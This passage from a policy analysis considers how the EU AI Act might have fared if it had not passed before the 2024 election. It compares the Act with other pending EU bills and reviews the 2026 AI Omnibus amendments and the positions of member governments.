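| Payment services | Reduce fraud and update rules for payment firms | First reading closed | Open, provisional deal reached |
| Financial data access | Let customers share financial data with other firms | First reading open, committee position | Open, in trilogues |
| Child sexual abuse regulation | Make online services act against abuse material | First reading open, negotiating mandate | Open, Council position agreed in November 2025 |
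| Green Claims Directive | Make companies prove environmental claims | First reading closed | Open, talks halted |

By then, two of the nine bills had become law, three had been withdrawn and four were still open, though one of those four, the payment services rules, needed little more than the final votes. The two that became law were the GDPR enforcement rules, now Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, and the toy safety rules, now Regulation (EU) 2025/2509. Neither was among the joint priorities for 2023–2024, whereas all three of the withdrawn bills were. The EU institutions' public commitment to finishing a bill evidently did little to protect it after the election.

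Nine bills are too few for a meaningful percentage, and the selection includes the two best-known withdrawals of 2025, which makes the Commission look harsher than it was. Leaving out the patents bill, for example, would cut the share of withdrawals from a third to a quarter. The group is more useful for showing how a bill could fail, and the Green Claims Directive is the most instructive example.

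Parliament had closed its first reading on the green claims bill in March 2024, and the Council agreed its position that June. In June 2025, days before what was meant to be the last trilogue, a Commission spokesperson announced that the Commission intended to withdraw the bill, after the EPP had asked for it to be withdrawn. Italy then dropped its support, and the Polish presidency of the Council called off the meeting. The Commission later explained that it objected to extending the rules to the smallest companies, which it had wanted to exempt. This was close to the argument that the Court had accepted in 2015. The Commission did not withdraw the bill at once. *Inside the EU Commission's 2026 work programme*, by the packaging industry association EUROPEN, reported that the bill was still among the pending proposals for 2026 and that its prospects were in doubt.

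In November 2025, Parliament voted to challenge the patents bill's withdrawal in the Court of Justice. If the Court rules on the case, it may settle how much justification the Commission needs to drop a bill on which Parliament has already adopted a position.

### The closest match for the AI Act

The AI Liability Directive had a similar subject and similar opponents to the AI Act, but it was much easier to drop. Neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on it after more than two years. It also had a partial substitute, because negotiators had added rules on software to the EU's general product liability law in late 2023, as heise online reported.

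Another argument against the AI Liability Directive relied on the AI Act itself. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, argued that the AI Act and the product liability rules already gave companies enough legal certainty. That argument would have been much weaker if the AI Act had still been pending. Opponents of the AI Act could not have made the same argument, because the EU had no earlier general law on AI. The fate of the AI Liability Directive is therefore weak evidence about what the Commission would have done with an unfinished AI Act.

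The ePrivacy Regulation is a better example of how the AI Act could have failed. Like the AI Act, it had a mandate from Parliament and a position from the Council, but the two institutions could not agree. The Commission gave up on it in February 2025, eight years after proposing it and four years after the Council had agreed its position. At that point the AI Act would have been less than four years old, and the Council's position on it just over two. A deadlock over general-purpose models could eventually have led the Commission to give up on the AI Act too, though probably not in the first year of the new term.

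The AI Act was procedurally most similar to the GDPR enforcement rules. Parliament had voted on those rules in plenary in April 2024 but left the first reading open, as it had with the AI Act. The Council agreed its position days after the election, negotiators reached a deal in June 2025, and the rules became law before the end of the year. The AI Act was a much larger and more disputed law, but its negotiators had got further before the election. At the same pace as the GDPR rules, it could have been adopted in the second half of 2025.

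The Green Claims Directive is the closest political match to the AI Act. Both bills imposed new duties on companies, came close to agreement and faced doubts from some large member states. The main difference is that the EPP wanted the green claims bill withdrawn but had backed the AI Act. Von der Leyen also had more to lose from withdrawing the AI Act. She had promised it in 2019, and dropping it would have left member states free to write the 27 sets of rules she warned about in Paris.

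Draghi's criticism would have weighed against the Act, but the Commission could have answered it without withdrawing the bill. It could have raised the computing threshold, cut the overlaps with the GDPR or given small companies lighter duties, by changing its own proposal or pressing for changes in the trilogues. It could also have threatened to withdraw the bill if Parliament refused the changes, as it did over green claims. That threat would have been more credible in 2025 than in 2023, when the Commission was still trying to finish the Act before the election.

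## What the 2026 amendments suggest about a delayed Act

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, in November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force. Parliament and the governments agreed on the changes the following spring. An unfinished bill would have gone to the same Parliament and Commission, and to many of the same governments. Their talks on the Omnibus are the closest thing to a test of what they would have done with it, though an imperfect one because the Act was already law.

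### From a call for a pause to a deal

Draghi made the case for delay in a speech on 16 September 2025, published as *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025). He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that codes of practice and guidelines had made companies' responsibilities clearer. But he wanted to pause the next stage, the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as health and critical infrastructure, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by the risks they had actually shown. That would have been a different kind of law, since the Act's high-risk duties apply before a system goes on sale.

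Businesses had repeatedly asked the EU to "stop the clock", as Euronews noted, and so had some governments. *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, by Fredrik Erixon of the think tank ECIPE, mentions several, including Denmark, which called for a pause as it was taking over the Council presidency in mid-2025. That autumn the German government sent Brussels ten pages of requested changes to EU digital law, some far-reaching, according to heise's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*.

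The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) followed on 19 November. The main argument for delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them.

Negotiators expected to finish at a trilogue on 28 April 2026, but the talks broke down over AI in industrial products. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. Section A held twelve, covering goods such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, and AI safety components in those goods had to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the requirements apply through the sector's own rules. Agence Europe reported that Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B and that several governments refused.

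The negotiators met again eight days later and reached a deal early on 7 May. They moved one of the twelve laws, the one on machinery. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were due to begin.

### What the Omnibus changed

The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its main effects on the Act are these:

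| Part of the Act | As adopted in 2024 | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | Directly under the Act | Under machinery law, with matching duties due by August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
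| Sexual deepfakes of real people and child abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Earlier bans | In force since February 2025 | Kept |
| Duties on general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Kept |

The postponement permanently exempts some high-risk systems. Those already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply unless their makers significantly change the design. A company that launches a tool for sorting job applications in mid-2027 can keep selling the same version after December 2027 without meeting the requirements. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply from launch. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

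The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people. For the eleven product laws left in Section A, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where equivalent requirements in sector law can replace the Act's, without lowering the overall level of protection.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) worry about trade-offs of this kind. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and never engages the emergency brake, and they fear a two-year wait before machinery law requires the safeguards that the Act would have imposed. Most of that wait comes from the general postponement, since high-risk AI in other products also has until August 2028. The machinery exemption itself will leave a gap only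 if the Commission is late with the new rules or makes them weaker.

Descriptions of the result vary with what people had hoped for. Dhulia called the rules "watered-down" in *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (2026). The European Parliament stressed in a press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the law's main provisions and risk-based approach remained. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the high-risk duties excessive, wrote in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and had only bought time. Raposo has a point about the substance of the high-risk rules, since the negotiators did not shorten the Act's list of high-risk uses and left the core requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight almost untouched.

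### The duties on general-purpose models

The Omnibus kept the rules on general-purpose models that had nearly stopped the Act in 2023. Developers have the same duties as before, and the computing threshold that Draghi criticised in 2024 remains. The amendments change these rules only in how the Commission assesses the codes of practice that developers can use to show compliance. They also extend the powers of the Commission's AI Office over some of the systems built on these models.

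By 2025 these duties had become much less controversial. Most of the major developers had signed the codes, and Draghi counted this part of the Act among those that were working. European industry was now more concerned about its own products. Before the resumed trilogue, the heads of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia, SAP and Siemens published an open letter asking for industrial AI to be free of overlapping rules, according to heise's *Wake-up call from industry*. Mistral was also among the companies linked to the 2023 resistance.

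A delayed Act would not have had this advantage. Developers signed the codes because the Act was in force, and in the winter of 2024–25 the duties would still have been an untested proposal. Their survival in 2026 shows that governments could accept them once the industry had, but it is much weaker evidence that the same governments would have voted for them beforehand.

New events might have helped, though. In *A view from Brussels*, Isabelle Roccia of the IAPP points out that ChatGPT led lawmakers to widen the Act in the first negotiation, and that scandals over fake nudes did so again in the second. Parliament proposed the ban on "nudification" apps after the chatbot Grok had produced huge numbers of sexualised images of women and minors. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reported that, at the time of the failed April trilogue, Parliament's internal market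 committee was inviting the American developer Anthropic to a hearing about Mythos, a model Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities. A bill still open in 2025 or 2026 would have met more of these events, which so far have tended to broaden the Act.

### Where governments stood

The mood in the Council had changed by the time an unfinished Act could have returned to it. On 8 November 2024, two days after Metsola's letter about unfinished bills, EU leaders called for "launching a simplification revolution" in their Budapest declaration, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Germany's coalition had just collapsed. Friedrich Merz became chancellor in May 2025, around the time a revived bill might have reached its final trilogues.

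Merz wanted a much narrower Act. At the Hannover Messe industrial fair on 19 April 2026, he promised to press for easier rules and, where possible, to free industrial AI from a "regulatory straightjacket", in the translation carried by Daily Maverick (2026). His coalition was divided over this. The day before the April trilogue, the Social Democrats in the German parliament wrote to urge their colleagues in Brussels to oppose any weakening of the Act's common approach across sectors. They warned of gaps in protection and thought the changes would help foreign companies more than European ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

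A divided German government could have made a delayed Act harder to pass. German governments often abstain in the Council when the coalition parties disagree, and an abstention there has the same effect as a vote against. Germany's population would then not have counted toward the majority the bill needed.

Other governments resisted Merz. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Council rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI five days before the April trilogue. Agence Europe named Spain, Denmark, Austria, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Slovakia and Hungary among the opponents of Parliament's proposal. The opposition of Denmark and Austria is surprising, because Denmark had called for a pause the year before and Austria had reportedly favoured looser rules on general-purpose models in January 2024. Evidently, governments could want more time, or lighter duties in one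 chapter, without wanting to dismantle the Act.

The same distinction appears in a request from ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland. These countries could easily have blocked a law together, but according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*, they asked only for clarity about the overlap with machinery law and for more realistic deadlines. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, said after the failed trilogue that his country was "in favour of simplification, but not deregulation". Even the German position was more modest than Merz's speech. At the same ministerial meeting, the German state secretary Markus Richter recommended moving industrial regulation and leaving the rest of Section A where it was. Table.Media reported that the German government had hoped for more than it got in May but accepted the deal.

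The deeper cuts had more support in Parliament than among the governments. The EPP wanted a lighter regime for all industrial sectors, Renew wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and AI sold between businesses, and the ECR wanted to cut duties for systems unrelated to safety. In 2023 Parliament had defended the stricter text against the governments, but by 2026 it wanted looser rules for industrial AI than they did.

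### What failure would have meant

In simplified terms, negotiators could end up with the full Act, a lighter Act that leaves industrial AI to sector law, or no Act at all. In 2026 the full Act would remain if they failed to agree. Spain and its allies preferred it to the lighter one, so they could reject Parliament's proposal and keep the stricter rules. Merz and the EPP needed an agreement to change anything, and they got the change they wanted for only one product law out of twelve.

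If the Act had still been a bill, failure to pass it would have left the EU with no AI law. Spain, the Social Democrats and the Greens would presumably have preferred a lighter Act to none, so governments that cared less about having a law could have demanded concessions from them. Even with the same preferences on all sides, the result would probably have been weaker than the current Act. For example, all twelve product laws might have gone to Section B. The seven governments that Agence Europe named have only a little over a fifth of the EU's population, too little to block a bill by themselves, and blocking it would also have meant losing the rest of the Act.

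How much weaker depends on whether the sceptics would really have preferred no law. A threat to walk away works only if the other side believes it. Germany asked for exemptions and Denmark for a pause, but neither asked the EU to repeal the Act. Many companies also had reasons to want one set of European rules. In their letter, the chief executives complained about the fragmented European market, and Germany's TÜV association, which represents product testers, warned that going back to separate sector rules would create a new patchwork. The sceptical governments could probably have won large concessions, but a threat to let the bill die would have been less convincing.

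Without a deal in 2026, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August with the standards unfinished and many supervisors not yet in place, which was somewhat uncomfortable for the Act's defenders too. When the April talks failed, Kim van Sparrentak, who negotiated for the Greens, accused the EPP of risking "a total legal vacuum of chaos" in Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026). Her colleague Markéta Gregorová feared losing the ban on nudification apps. This was partly an attack on a rival group, but it also shows that supporters of the Act wanted a deal before August. Some of their concessions, especially the postponement, therefore reflect incomplete preparations more than a general wish for weaker rules.

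The negotiators resumed talks within eight days because duties under the Act were due to start in August. An Act still unfinished after the 2024 election would have had no such deadline, because no duties would have been about to start. Prolonged delay was therefore a bigger danger than the Omnibus suggests. The ePrivacy Regulation also had no such deadline, and it stalled for eight years.

The Omnibus made targeted amendments, so negotiators never had to agree again on the list of bans or the duties of model developers. If the Act had been delayed, they would also have had to settle every disputed line, and governments could have traded concessions on one chapter for concessions on another.

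### Judgments in hindsight

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission and later left, thinks lawmakers rushed it. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes his September 2025 interview with the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, in which he said that "under the influence of alarmism and time pressure solid laws are not created". He said ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finalising its position, and that with the election approaching "everyone was keen to pass a law fast". Mazzini now wants the EU to stop the Act and undo what already applies, or to change it substantially.

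If he is right, missing the deadline might have done some good. But the deadline explains only part of what critics dislike. Erixon finds big problems in the Act's basic legal concepts, not only in the late rules on general-purpose models. The Silicon Continent essay, which is hostile to the Act, makes a similar point about the high-risk categories, which were there before the rush. In 2026 the complaints were mostly about high-risk duties and product law, which had been in the bill since 2021. Negotiators with another year to talk would not have removed those parts unless they wanted to.

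Erixon also thinks a pause achieves little, because it delays the rules without improving them. He would rather cancel the Act and write a better one. If the Act had missed its deadline, the Commission could have done something similar by withdrawing its proposal and starting again. But in 2026, when the Act was open for amendment and Draghi's criticism was well known, the Commission did not propose replacing it.

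Silicon Continent attributes this to lawmakers' incentives. The Commission and Parliament have little money to spend, so officials and members build their careers on passing laws, and those who fought over a law's details are reluctant to admit that it was a mistake. The essay does not discuss a delayed Act, but the career incentive implies that the people in charge after June 2024 would still have wanted to pass it. The reluctance to admit a mistake would have helped the Act less, since a bill that has not passed is easier to abandon than a law. Both incentives can also be overcome. The Commission dropped dozens of bills in 2025, and it proposed the Omnibus two months after the essay complained that there was no push to fix the Act.

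Others saw the new climate as a threat. Lazaro Cabrera warned in February 2025 that Europe's deregulatory turn was putting the Act at risk. Just before the Omnibus proposal, critics quoted by Markeviciute said the Commission was about to deregulate core elements of the Act and of EU privacy law, while Virkkunen was already promising another round of simplification. The Act was already in force when these warnings were made, and an unfinished bill would have had less protection in the same climate.

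Roccia comes closest to asking what a delay would have changed. She calls the 2024 deadline "self-inflicted" and wonders whether a bit more time would have prevented some of the shortcomings that the Omnibus had to fix. This is plausible for the Act's overlap with product law, since Voss was already asking negotiators in June 2023 to deal with overlaps. But more time would not have guaranteed careful work. The Omnibus had its own deadline, and Amnesty International's *Open Letter* called it "procedurally deeply flawed".

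A delay might have made little difference to when most of the high-risk duties began to apply. The Act gave companies two years after its entry into force to prepare for them. If it had entered into force in December 2025, about when the GDPR enforcement rules became law, those two years would have ended in December 2027, the date the Omnibus set. The delay would have had more effect on the bans and the duties on general-purpose models. With their original lead times of six months and a year, the bans would have started in the middle of 2026 instead of February 2025, and the duties on models in December 2026 instead of August 2025.

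None of these writers says outright whether a delayed Act would have survived. The Act's negotiators, including Benifei, Tudorache, Voss, Zenner and Benifei's adviser Laura Caroli, do not appear to have answered the question publicly either.
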